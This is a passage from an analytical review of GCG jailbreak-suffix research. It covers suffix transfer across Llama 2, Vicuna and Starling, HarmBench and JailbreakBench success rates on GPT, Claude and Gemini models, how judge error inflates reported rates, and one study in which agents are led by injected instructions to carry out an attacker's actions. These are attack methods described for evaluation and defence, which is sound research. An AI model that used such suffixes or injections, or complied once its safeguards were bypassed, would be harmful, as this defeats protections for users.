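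A suffix could fail even on the model it was optimised on. The three suffixes optimised directly on Llama2-13B had a mean ΔASR of 4.0 points, or one request in 25. Two of them produced no harmful answers, so the third must have worked on three requests. Of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two failed completely on both.

The researchers also reproduced the 2023 transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little to GPT-4, but based no conclusions on these models.

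### Models that copied refusals

The study's sharpest contrast is between preference-optimised models and models fine-tuned only on example answers. To examine it, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which had no chat or safety training, in several ways. They trained one of the resulting models, DistilLlama2-7B, on single-turn conversations in which Llama2-7B-Chat had written the answers. If learning to refuse also made a model robust to suffixes, DistilLlama2-7B should have learned to refuse and become robust.

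The table compares four models built on the same base. The third column gives the percentage of harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over five test collections. The last column gives the ΔASR that Meade and colleagues report after the first 100 steps of a search on the model itself.

| Model | Training after the base model | Harmful without attack | ΔASR after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
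| Llama2-7B-Chat | Meta's own, including RLHF | 0.00 | 0 |
| DistilLlama2-7B | imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.20 | 40 or more |
| Saferpaca-7B | general examples plus 2,000 on safety | 2.10 | 40 or more |
| SelfAlign-7B | examples a base model wrote under short human guidelines | 4.81 | 40 or more |

On harmful requests without a suffix, DistilLlama2-7B behaved almost identically to Llama2-7B-Chat, the model it imitated. It gave harmful answers less often than Starling-7B-beta, which averaged 1.02%. But a suffix search got past its refusals within a few steps, while the same number of steps failed against Llama2-7B-Chat. DistilLlama2-7B had reproduced the refusals but not the robustness, and testing only ordinary harmful requests would not have revealed the difference.

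Imitation-trained models were also more vulnerable to suffixes optimised on other models, though not uniformly. For each target, Meade and colleagues used the source set, out of 21, that transferred best, excluding suffixes optimised on the target itself. Even then, they saw almost no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta, but a good deal to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B. They regard a ΔASR of about 20 points as substantial for transfer, since most suffixes reached 50 points or less even on the model they were optimised on.

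Suffixes that worked on an imitation-trained model usually also worked on new requests to the same model. On the four models that the researchers examined most closely, the increase in attack success rate (ΔASR) was higher on the 25 unused requests from the AdvBench subset than on the 25 used to find the suffixes. The suffixes also worked on collections of requests about hate speech, controversial subjects and malicious intent. Success was lower on Q-Harm, possibly in part because some of its entries are harmless, such as a question about which country the Dutch live in.

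These suffixes were therefore fairly universal across requests on the kind of model the 2023 searches had targeted, but several were useless on Llama 2.

### Alternative explanations for the gap

Preference optimisation may make models resistant to suffixes. The four models in the table above all start from the same base, so differences in architecture, tokenizer or pretraining text can't account for a gap between them. The researchers also trained their three imitation models with Llama 2's own chat format and system prompt.

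Llama2-7B-Chat and DistilLlama2-7B differ in more than the training method. Meade and colleagues point out that several of the preference-optimised models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that developers can train against them. DistilLlama2-7B was trained on one set of ordinary conversations. Its weakness shows that copying another model's answers was not enough to protect it, but doesn't show which part of Meta's process made the original robust.

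In a better-controlled comparison in the journal version, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, on the same dataset, one by imitation and the other by DPO. Attacks succeeded as quickly against the DPO copy as against the imitation copy, and the mean ΔASR was similar. If preference optimisation were sufficient for robustness, the DPO copy should have been clearly harder to attack. The researchers suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work properly, and they acknowledge that data and scale may matter independently of the training method.

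Their suspicion may be right, but this pair, the only one in the study that isolates the training method, does not show the expected difference. The evidence supports a correlation across well-known models but does not establish its cause.

OpenChat-3.5-7B doesn't fit the simple account either. It had no preference optimisation for safety, yet suffixes from the 2023 source sets failed on it. It uses the same unusual chat format as the two Starling models, which suggests a common origin. Part of Starling's resistance may therefore come from something it shares with OpenChat.

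Differences in system prompts could also help to explain why OpenChat behaved like the preference-optimised models. In these experiments, Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat all ran with a long instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while the prompts for Vicuna, Guanaco, Koala and MPT asked for qualities such as helpfulness and politeness. System prompts can't explain all the results, because Gemma resisted transfer without one, and DistilLlama2-7B was easy to attack although its training had included the long instruction.

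The 2023 source sets also consisted entirely of models without preference optimisation for safety. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling may have resisted the suffixes because they had this training, or because they differed from the source models in other ways. Searching on preference-optimised models should separate these explanations, but many of those searches produced no working suffix. If a suffix fails on the model it was found on, its failure on other models is weak evidence of how well working suffixes transfer.

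*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) finds that GCG is less likely to succeed on models after fine-tuning and adversarial training (training on examples of attacks), though it can still find suffixes that work on them.

The failed searches weaken the evidence about preference-optimised models as sources of suffixes more than the evidence about them as targets, because suffixes optimised on Vicuna worked well on Vicuna and still failed on Llama 2. Whether the search or the transfer fails makes little difference to an attacker with ordinary computing power. Meade and colleagues argue that their 24-hour searches already used more computing power than an average attacker has.

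### "Reliable" and "consistent" transfer

The study's conclusion depends on two majority thresholds. A method counts as "reliable" if most runs produce good suffixes, and transfer counts as "consistent" if it succeeds on most of the other models.

These definitions are more demanding than the possibility claim in the 2023 abstract, but much less demanding than a claim that a suffix works on every model. Neither definition sets a minimum ΔASR for a suffix to count as "good" or as having transferred.

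Whether transfer counts as consistent also depends on the choice of targets. A suffix from Vicuna-7B can be tested on 12 other models, six of which are preference-optimised. If it fails on those six, it can succeed on at most six of 12, which is not a majority. With both Vicuna models as sources, it can succeed on at most five of 11. So once transfer to the preference-optimised models had failed, no result on the other models could have made transfer consistent.

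The same suffix might have counted as transferring consistently in a sample with two models trained by preference optimisation and eleven trained by imitation. The choice of targets is defensible because developers were moving towards preference optimisation, and models trained that way are harder to jailbreak. But "not consistent" describes this particular mix of 13 models, so the separate results for each group are more informative.

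The journal version has a milder title and milder wording. The 2024 abstract denied that the suffixes were universal, while the 2025 abstract denies that they are "consistently transferable", and a rebuttal of "reliable universal transfer" became a rebuttal of "strong transfer". The description of the results became harsher, however, changing from "inconsistent" to "poor and inconsistent". Dropping "universal" makes the wording more exact, because few readers of the 2023 paper would have taken the word to mean every model in existence. Showing that suffixes fail on some models therefore refutes a claim that the 2023 paper hadn't clearly made.

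### Other attacks and short answers

Meade and colleagues tested only GCG in the first version and listed this as a limitation. For the journal version they added BEAST, which builds a string token by token without gradients, and AutoDAN, which repeatedly rewrites readable jailbreak text and keeps the best variants. They used two source sets, Vicuna-7B alone and both Vicuna models together. Transfer was again inconsistent, and particularly poor to the preference-optimised models.

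The BEAST attacks that Meade and colleagues generated were much weaker than the published ones. Their mean ASR on new requests was 35.8% on Vicuna-7B, compared with the 84.4% BEAST's developers had reported, and 11.7% on Vicuna-13B, compared with 68.1%. Because these attacks worked so poorly on their own source models, they are a weak test of transfer.

AutoDAN attacks optimised on Vicuna-7B had a mean ASR of 46.7% on that model, 97.3% on Guanaco-7B and zero on Llama2-7B-Chat. The AutoDAN paper had reported only 6.35% on Llama2-7B-Chat. The rate on the source model is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on other models. The failure on Llama 2 also shows that poor transfer to that model was not limited to gibberish suffixes.

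The study also can't show whether transfer changes in larger models, because the largest it tested had 13 billion parameters. Answers were cut off after 64 tokens, so the judge scored little more than the opening. It could count an answer as a successful attack if the model started to comply and then stopped, or as a failed one if the model began with a disclaimer and then complied.

An answer's opening can also mislead. One suffix from Starling-7B-alpha made Starling-7B-beta begin with "Sure" but then give advice on preventing the crime in the request. Meade and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 256 answers and found good but imperfect agreement. They did not assess whether harmful answers were relevant or useful.

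### What 13 models can establish

Suppose that a suffix had succeeded on all 13 models. This would have looked like strong support for universality across models, but it would still have been compatible with many failures elsewhere. Let f be the share of all relevant models on which the suffix fails, and suppose that the 13 are independent random draws from that population. The probability of success on every one of them is

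(1 − f)¹³.

The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05

1 − f = 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.794

f ≈ 0.206

Even if the suffix had worked on every model tested, it could still fail on up to about 21% of models. Lowering that limit to 5% would require testing a suffix on 59 models without a failure.

The true limit is higher because the 13 models were not independent draws. They came from eight named families, some of which are related. If models from the same family always behaved alike, there would be only eight independent observations, and the limit would rise to 31%. No formula can correct for the choice of models, either. The researchers picked models that were available and well known in early 2024, and nobody can randomly sample models that have not been released.

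The same reasoning applies to failures. If a suffix fails on all six preference-optimised models, and the six are independent draws, it could still work on up to 39% of such models. If the three families count as one observation each, the limit rises to 63%. One clear failure refutes the claim that a suffix works on every model, but estimating what share of models it works on requires a large and varied sample.

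The number of suffixes matters too. If none of three runs on a source set produces a transferable suffix, the true chance of getting one could still be as high as 63% per run. This is a concern because *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found wide variation between suffixes on the newer Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. An average over three runs estimates the typical suffix poorly and may miss an exceptional one. Meade and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the number of runs and test on a diverse set of models.

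### Results on newer open models

Later studies have used newer models, though mostly not to repeat this experiment. Transfer is still uneven. Ball and colleagues found that successful transfer was common on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and rare on Llama 3.2.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, tested a larger set of attacks. It used GCG on 20 open models with 100 requests each, and tried the resulting 2,000 attacks on five targets. Without a defence, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 36% of the attacks from other models. The published reductions imply lower rates for the other four targets, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Qwen-1.5-14B and Phi-3-medium-14B.

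With a different set of requests and only five source models, the rate was 11.8% on Mistral and 5.3% over all five targets. Wertheizer and colleagues' figures suggest that one target was quite vulnerable and that the rate on it depended heavily on the requests and sources. This is weaker than the claim in their introduction that attacks such as GCG "consistently compromise" models from other families.

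Models also still differ in how easily a search succeeds on them. In the same study, attacks optimised on Mistral-7B worked on that model 77% of the time, but those optimised on Llama-3-8B worked on that model only 5% of the time. *Snare* (2026), another paper on defences, nevertheless reports that, of three open source models, Llama-3-8B produced the suffixes that transferred best to other architectures. The two papers used different set-ups, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together they count against a simple rule that suffixes from a robust model don't transfer, which the failed searches on Llama 2 might have suggested.

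*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) directly addresses the problem of failed searches in a related attack, prompt injection. In this attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The researchers used GCG to optimise strings placed before and after the hidden instruction. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. Software could verify this without judging the text of an answer.

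GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases on Qwen3-4B. Strings from that model transferred partly to other Qwen3 models and largely failed on other families. Hofer and colleagues counted only the cases in which the search had worked on its source model, so strings that had never worked can't explain the failures across families. These rates don't carry over to jailbreak suffixes, because making an agent take a specific action is harder than making a chatbot begin a harmful answer.

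## Standardised benchmarks and how success is counted

The replications used different requests, answer lengths and judges, so a difference between two of their success rates may come from the models, the suffixes or the measurement. A benchmark reduces this uncertainty. Its developers publish a fixed set of harmful requests, a maximum answer length, a judge and a list of target models, so that others can test new attacks under the same conditions. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks and found that the papers' comparisons rarely overlapped.

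The benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench both test GCG suffixes from open models on commercial ones. In both, the suffixes succeeded much more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. This ordering is more reliable than the exact rates, because changing the judge or the answer length can shift a rate by tens of percentage points.

### HarmBench's requests and counting rules

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Of its 510 requests, 400 are text-only: 200 "standard" requests similar to those in AdvBench, 100 "contextual" requests with a background passage, and 100 requests for copyrighted material. The other 110 include an image. The researchers also counted the distinct requests in older collections and found only 58 in AdvBench, the source of the 2023 requests.

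Every model writes up to 512 tokens and always picks the most probable next token. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to judge the answers to most requests. As in 2023, an answer counts as a success if the model carries out the request or clearly tries to. Faulty code and harmful answers with a warning attached count, but vague answers and mere discussion of the request do not. For copyright requests, the answer must actually reproduce the protected text, so success rates are low for almost every model.

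For the transfer version of GCG, Mazeika and colleagues used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna as source models. Unlike the 2023 source set, this one includes models trained for safety with RLHF. It is still narrow, because the Vicuna version in HarmBench is a fine-tuned Llama 2, so all four sources derive from Llama 2.

The rates also differ in kind from the best-known figures of 2023. HarmBench's ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed, so extra suffixes can't raise it merely by giving each request more chances. However, attack methods in HarmBench receive the requests before producing their attempts, so the rates measure transfer between models, not whether a suffix works on requests that the search never used.

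### HarmBench results on closed models

The table gives the ASR in percent for the eight closed models that received text requests. None of these models was a source model. The ΔASR column covers the standard requests.

| Target | Standard, no suffix | Standard, with suffix | ΔASR | All text, no suffix | All text, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | 16.5 | 45.6 | 29.1 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
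| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 35.0 | 55.8 | 20.8 | 33.0 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo 1106 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 22.3 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

On the standard requests, the suffixes raised the success rate by more than 20 points on the two GPT-3.5 snapshots and by 14 points or less on the other models. The average increase across the eight models was 10.5 points.

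The results would look quite different without the baseline columns, which show how often each model gave harmful answers to requests with no suffix. Gemini Pro gave harmful answers to 18.0% of all text requests, with or without a suffix. With suffixes, GPT-4 0613 and GPT-4 Turbo 1106 had similar rates of 22.0% and 22.3%, but the suffixes added one percentage point for GPT-4 0613 and 13 for GPT-4 Turbo 1106. GPT-4 0613 answered fewer of the contextual requests with a suffix (47.5%) than without one (52.0%).

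The Anthropic and Google rates measure the models and their filters together. Mazeika and colleagues note that the Claude and Gemini APIs included filters that users could not turn off. As far as they knew, OpenAI's API had no such filter. They left out OpenAI's March 2023 snapshots because the company had not promised to keep them available after June 2024, so HarmBench does not retest gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 version used in the 2023 experiment.

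A model with a low rate in the table may still be vulnerable to other kinds of jailbreak. HarmBench also includes readable prompts that a language model wrote and refined by testing them on GPT-4. These succeeded on 81.9% of the standard requests to GPT-4 Turbo 1106, nearly four times the rate for the suffixes, but on none of those to Claude 2.

### HarmBench results on open models

The next table covers only the standard requests and some of the open targets. ΔASR is defined as zero where the suffixes lowered the success rate, as they did on both versions of Zephyr.

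| Target | Source model? | No suffix | With suffix | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | yes | 0.0 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | yes | 0.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | no | 0.0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | yes | 21.5 | 83.7 | 62.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | yes | 13.5 | 71.8 | 58.3 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | no | 14.0 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | no | 7.0 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 46.0 | 84.3 | 38.3 |
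| Starling 7B | no | 65.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | no | 74.0 | 74.9 | 0.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | no | 83.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |
| Zephyr 7B + R2D2 | no | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Results on the four source models don't belong in an estimate of transfer, and they vary widely. The same search produced suffixes that worked on most requests to Vicuna but on only about one in seven to Llama 2. Llama 2 70B was not a source model, yet the suffixes worked on it about as often as on the 7B and 13B versions, which were. Meade and colleagues had found no reliable transfer between those two versions. With both in the source set, and 200 requests instead of 25, some transfer within the family does appear.

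Baichuan 2, a Chinese model family, does not fit well with the explanation that preference optimisation protects a model. According to Mazeika and colleagues, its developers filtered the pretraining text, ran red-teaming exercises and used reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. The suffixes still raised the success rate by 50 percentage points on the 7B version and 46 on the 13B version. Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer to the six preference-optimised models they tested, which did not include Baichuan.

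Zephyr's results call for caution for a different reason. Its developers used DPO, but to make the model more helpful, and it answered 83% of harmful requests without any attack. With a suffix, it answered 78.6%, which is one of the highest rates in the benchmark but 4.4 points lower than its rate without one.

Test conditions can greatly affect a model's results. In HarmBench, Starling answered 65% of plain requests, whereas the Starling-7B-beta that Meade and colleagues tested answered about 1%. They gave their version a long instruction to avoid harmful content, and used different requests and a different judge. HarmBench also identifies Starling as a fine-tuned version of OpenChat 3.5, which the earlier study had left open, so the resemblance between the two models in that study is to be expected.

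### JailbreakBench

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it. The benchmark limits answers to 150 tokens and uses Llama 3 70B as the judge, with a prompt written for the task.

The GCG test in this benchmark requires less of a suffix than the one in HarmBench. The researchers optimised a separate suffix for each request on Vicuna, then tried it with the same request on two OpenAI models. Each suffix had to work on only one request, so the test measures transfer between models but not universality across requests.

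The suffixes succeeded on 80% of the requests to Vicuna itself, 47% of those to GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and 4% of those to GPT-4-0125-Preview. The GPT-4 result is four successes in 100 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 9.8%. A search run directly on Llama 2 succeeded on only 3% of requests, so even full access to a model's weights did not guarantee a high success rate.

Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG rates, compared with earlier ones, mainly to selecting harder requests and using a more conservative judge. Results for other attacks support the first explanation. On Vicuna, for example, an attack in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts succeeded on 83% of the AdvBench requests but only 58% of the new ones. The difference was much smaller for GCG, whose suffixes succeeded on 50% of the AdvBench requests and 47% of the new ones on GPT-3.5.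 On GPT-4, they failed on all 18 AdvBench requests and succeeded on one of the 55 new ones. The groups are small, but the new requests seem to have done little to lower GCG's rates.

A stricter judge could well lower the rates. But neither the requests nor the judge explains the gap between 47% and 4%, since both were the same for the two models. Most of the gap must come from differences between the two OpenAI models, or in how closely each resembles Vicuna.

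The 47% is hard to interpret because the results table doesn't show how often the model answered the requests without a suffix. HarmBench found that the same GPT-3.5 snapshot answered 35% of its standard requests without one. If the model answered a similar share of JailbreakBench's requests, the suffixes added only about 12 points, but the baseline on those requests could be much lower. In a new test on 5 June 2024, after the researchers had released the suffixes, GCG's success rate on the GPT models had fallen to about 5%, which they attribute to probable safety patches.

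### Answer length

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model is allowed to generate can change the ASR by up to 30% when responses are checked against a list of refusal phrases. They considered comparisons between earlier papers practically meaningless because those papers did not use a common length.

The rule searches an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts a success if it finds none. If a model always picks the most probable token, its 512-token answer begins with exactly the words of its 64-token answer. The longer answer therefore contains any listed phrase found in the shorter one and may contain others, so extra tokens can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse.

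A judge that assesses the content of an answer can change its verdict in either direction depending on where the answer is cut off. Meade and colleagues cut answers off at 64 tokens, JailbreakBench at 150 and HarmBench at 512. HarmBench's limit is long because its developers wanted a length at which the measured success rate had stabilised.

### How a judge can turn a low rate into a high one

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 300 requests and their answers, then compared six candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

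| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Let p be the true share of answers that are harmful, f the share of harmless answers that a judge wrongly counts as harmful (its false-positive rate), and m the share of harmful answers that it misses. The reported rate is then

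reported ASR = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that an attack really succeeds on 5% of requests. With the error rates of the refusal-phrase rule, the reported ASR would be

0.05 × 0.909 + 0.95 × 0.642 ≈ 0.655.

A researcher would publish 65.5%, of which 4.5 points come from real successes and 61 from mistakes. Even the best judge in the table would report

0.05 × 0.945 + 0.95 × 0.116 ≈ 0.157,

or about three times the true rate. When nearly all answers are harmless, a judge has many chances to raise a false alarm and few to miss a success, so its false-positive rate matters far more than its overall agreement with experts. This is the usual situation in transfer tests on robust models.

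Llama Guard, by contrast, undercounts successes. With its error rates, a true success rate of 60% would be measured as 27%. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, but undercounting can't explain why they found no transfer to Llama 2, because the refusal-phrase rule gave the same result.

### Why the error rates do not carry over

It is tempting to take error rates from the JailbreakBench comparison and use them to correct published results. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

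p = (reported ASR − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the 4% on GPT-4, with the error rates of the Llama 3 70B judge that produced it, this becomes

(0.04 − 0.116) / (1 − 0.055 − 0.116) ≈ −0.09.

A success rate cannot be minus 9%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms on GPT-4's answers than on the 300 test cases. Other results in the same benchmark support this. A popular handwritten jailbreak scored exactly 0% on both OpenAI models, but a judge that flagged 11.6% of harmless answers would have reported about 12 successes per 100 failed attempts.

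The false-positive rate depends on what the harmless answers look like. The published percentages imply that 110 of the 300 test cases were harmful and 190 harmless. XS-Test, which includes innocent questions with alarming wording, supplied 100 of the harmless cases. A sensible model answers such questions, and because the answers contain no refusal phrase, the rule counts them as successful jailbreaks. A test of suffixes contains no such questions, and most failed attempts on a robust model end in a plain refusal, which the rule easily detects.

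XS-Test can't account for all of the rule's errors. The rule made 122 false alarms, so even if it was wrong about all 100 of XS-Test's innocent questions, it was also wrong about at least 22 of the 90 harmless answers to real attacks. That 24% error rate is enough to turn a true attack success rate of 5% into a reported 28%.

HarmBench's own judge shows the same dependence. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on HarmBench's validation set but 78.3% of the time in JailbreakBench, where it raised many false alarms on the XS-Test questions. It scored about five points higher than a GPT-4 judge on the HarmBench set and 12 points lower than one in JailbreakBench. The two GPT-4 judges assessed different cases and may have used different prompts, but the ranking of judges clearly depends on the answers they assess.

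### Eight judges on the same answers

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested this by giving the same answers to eight judges. They ran GCG with all 520 AdvBench instructions on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced 1,040 answers, and one of them labelled every answer by hand. These were direct attacks with a short search, so the success rates don't measure transfer, but the comparison of judges doesn't depend on how the suffixes were found.

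A human annotator found that GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight rejected 918 answers and accepted 10, but they disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the annotator had counted as successes. The rates differed by only a few points because most answers were easy to classify.

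The study includes two judges from the JailbreakBench comparison, so their error rates can be compared. The percentages for the 2026 study are calculated from its published counts.

| Judge | Answers labelled by | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rule | Chao and colleagues | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | Wan and colleagues | 2.7% | 14.6% |
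| HarmBench's judge | Chao and colleagues | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| HarmBench's judge | Wan and colleagues | 0.6% | 43.8% |

With the error rates from this new set, the refusal-phrase rule would give about 7% when the true rate is 5%, compared with 66% under the older error rates. The rule still made mistakes in both directions. Its list contains ordinary expressions such as "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer containing one of them counts as a refusal.

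Two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. HarmBench's judge gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed hardly any difference between the models. HarmBench's judge had missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews, and the moderation tool had flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Wan and colleagues point out that two papers, each using only one of these judges, could have reached opposite conclusions about which model was more robust.

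Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The human annotator's rule depended on the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer counted as harmful if the model supplied steps, even ones that wouldn't work. For fake news, the story had to be believable enough to do harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. Under HarmBench's criteria, an answer counts if the model carried out the request or tried to. Both standards are defensible, but they give different rates for the same answers.

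The cutoff score for success can matter as much as the choice of judge. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. GCG's success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Red teaming papers often don't explain how they define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 of them and found 66 that report an attack success rate, but only five in which the researchers developed their own definition of harm and 23 with no definition. The review covers papers from major conferences that describe their work as red teaming, so the proportions may differ for papers on suffixes. The human labels come from one person, and the researchers treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

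Large differences between attacks did persist when the judge changed. The study also tested an attack that edits the model's internal activations so that it stops refusing. Every judge gave this attack a higher success rate than GCG, by 58 to 91 points depending on the judge.

### Success rates and model size

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three newer open models and concluded that it succeeds less often as models get larger. Mazeika and colleagues had found no relation between size and robustness within model families. The table gives the 2025 results in percent, by judge and type of request.

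| Model | AdvBench, refusal-phrase rule | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7 | 39.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0 | 12.3 |

The simple rule gave success rates about 30 points higher than GPT-4o did for the same attacks on the two small models. Tan and colleagues regard GPT-4o as the more realistic judge, but they did not compare it with human labels in these experiments, so it is unclear how much of the gap is the rule's error. The rule was useless on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning rarely contained the usual refusal phrases.

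The downward trend is based on three models from three developers, which differ in training data, safety training and design as well as size. If size had no effect, three unrelated models would still fall in this order one time in six. On coding requests, the two small models had almost the same rate, so the trend there depends entirely on GPT-OSS-20B.

In HarmBench, direct GCG attacks succeeded on 34.5% of standard requests with Llama 2 7B, 56.0% with Orca 2 7B and 90.0% with Vicuna 7B, although the three models are the same size. The gap was even wider between two fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded on 90.5% of requests with Zephyr and on none with R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained against a constantly updated pool of GCG suffixes. Training alone can therefore produce a larger drop than the one in the 2025 study.

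Within families, size made little difference to direct attacks. Attack success rates for Llama 2 were 34.5%, 28.0% and 36.0% at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the other five families, the larger version was within seven points of the smaller and usually slightly easier to attack. The evidence for larger models is limited because only Llama 2 had a direct GCG result at 70 billion, while the other families only went from 7 to 13 or 14 billion.

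The transfer results in HarmBench weakly support the 2025 conclusion. On standard requests, the attack success rate was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in five of the six families. In Qwen, it fell from 48.4% at 7 billion parameters to 36.6% at 72 billion. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Two of the six families also supplied the source models.

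The two findings are compatible, since one compares different families and the other compares sizes within a family. The 2025 study also includes models far smaller than any in HarmBench, and very small models may be easier to attack. Tan and colleagues gave every model the same limited number of search steps. They suggest that large models are harder to search, but stopping the search too early on large models would produce the same pattern. To separate the effects of size and training, someone would have to attack several sizes of one family, from less than a billion parameters upwards, and continue each search until it stopped improving.

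### Which rates can be compared

The fall in published success rates against GPT-4 may not reflect greater resistance, because the requests, source models, answer lengths and judges all changed along with the snapshots. The better Vicuna suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests in 2023, the HarmBench suffixes on 14.0% and 21.0% of standard requests for two later snapshots, and the JailbreakBench suffixes on 4% for a still later one. In HarmBench, the only comparison of GPT-4 snapshots under equal conditions, the newer snapshot was more vulnerable. The suffixes raised its success rate 14 points above its baseline, compared with 4 points for the older one.

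Both benchmarks tested GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106, with attack success rates of 55.8% in HarmBench and 47% in JailbreakBench. They still differed in other ways, including the suffixes they used. HarmBench used suffixes from four source models, while JailbreakBench used a separate suffix for each request, found on Vicuna. The gap of about nine points therefore doesn't show which kind of suffix transfers better.

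Readers can fairly compare targets within one benchmark if each success rate is reported with the rate for plain requests. They can also compare the same model with and without a suffix if the study used one judge for both, though a judge that misreads gibberish or confused answers can still distort the difference. A small difference needs to be checked with a second judge, as Wan and colleagues recommend, and against a sample of answers labelled by people.

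A ranking of models that recurs across papers is more informative than any single percentage. Claude 2 had the lowest attack success rate of the commercial models in the 2023 benchmark, and its rate was again close to zero in HarmBench. GPT-3.5 was easier to attack than GPT-4 in both. Because the two benchmarks used different requests and judges, these agreements could be accidental only if the errors in both ran in the same direction.

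Researchers can make older success rates comparable by running one judge over the stored answers from several studies. Chao and colleagues publish the prompts, the answers and the judge's verdicts for such reuse. For an open model, the prompts alone are enough, since anyone can generate the answers again. But a company may alter or withdraw a commercial model, and its original answers can then be judged again only if they were saved.

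## Commercial systems after the attack was disclosed

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it, and they expected the examples in the paper to stop working. Many apparently did, but it is much harder to establish what the companies changed. A company can block a string, add a filter, retrain a model or rewrite its instructions without announcing it, and users may see the same refusal in each case.

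### Disclosure and the companies' statements

The researchers had not originally planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had already succeeded against Meta's open chatbot when one team member, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. The researchers were surprised that it worked.

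The companies had little time to prepare. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* on Thursday 27 July, the day of publication, that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. A few days are enough to block a known string, but hardly enough to retrain a large model and test it. Meta, which the paper also lists among the companies informed, could improve later versions of Llama but not the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

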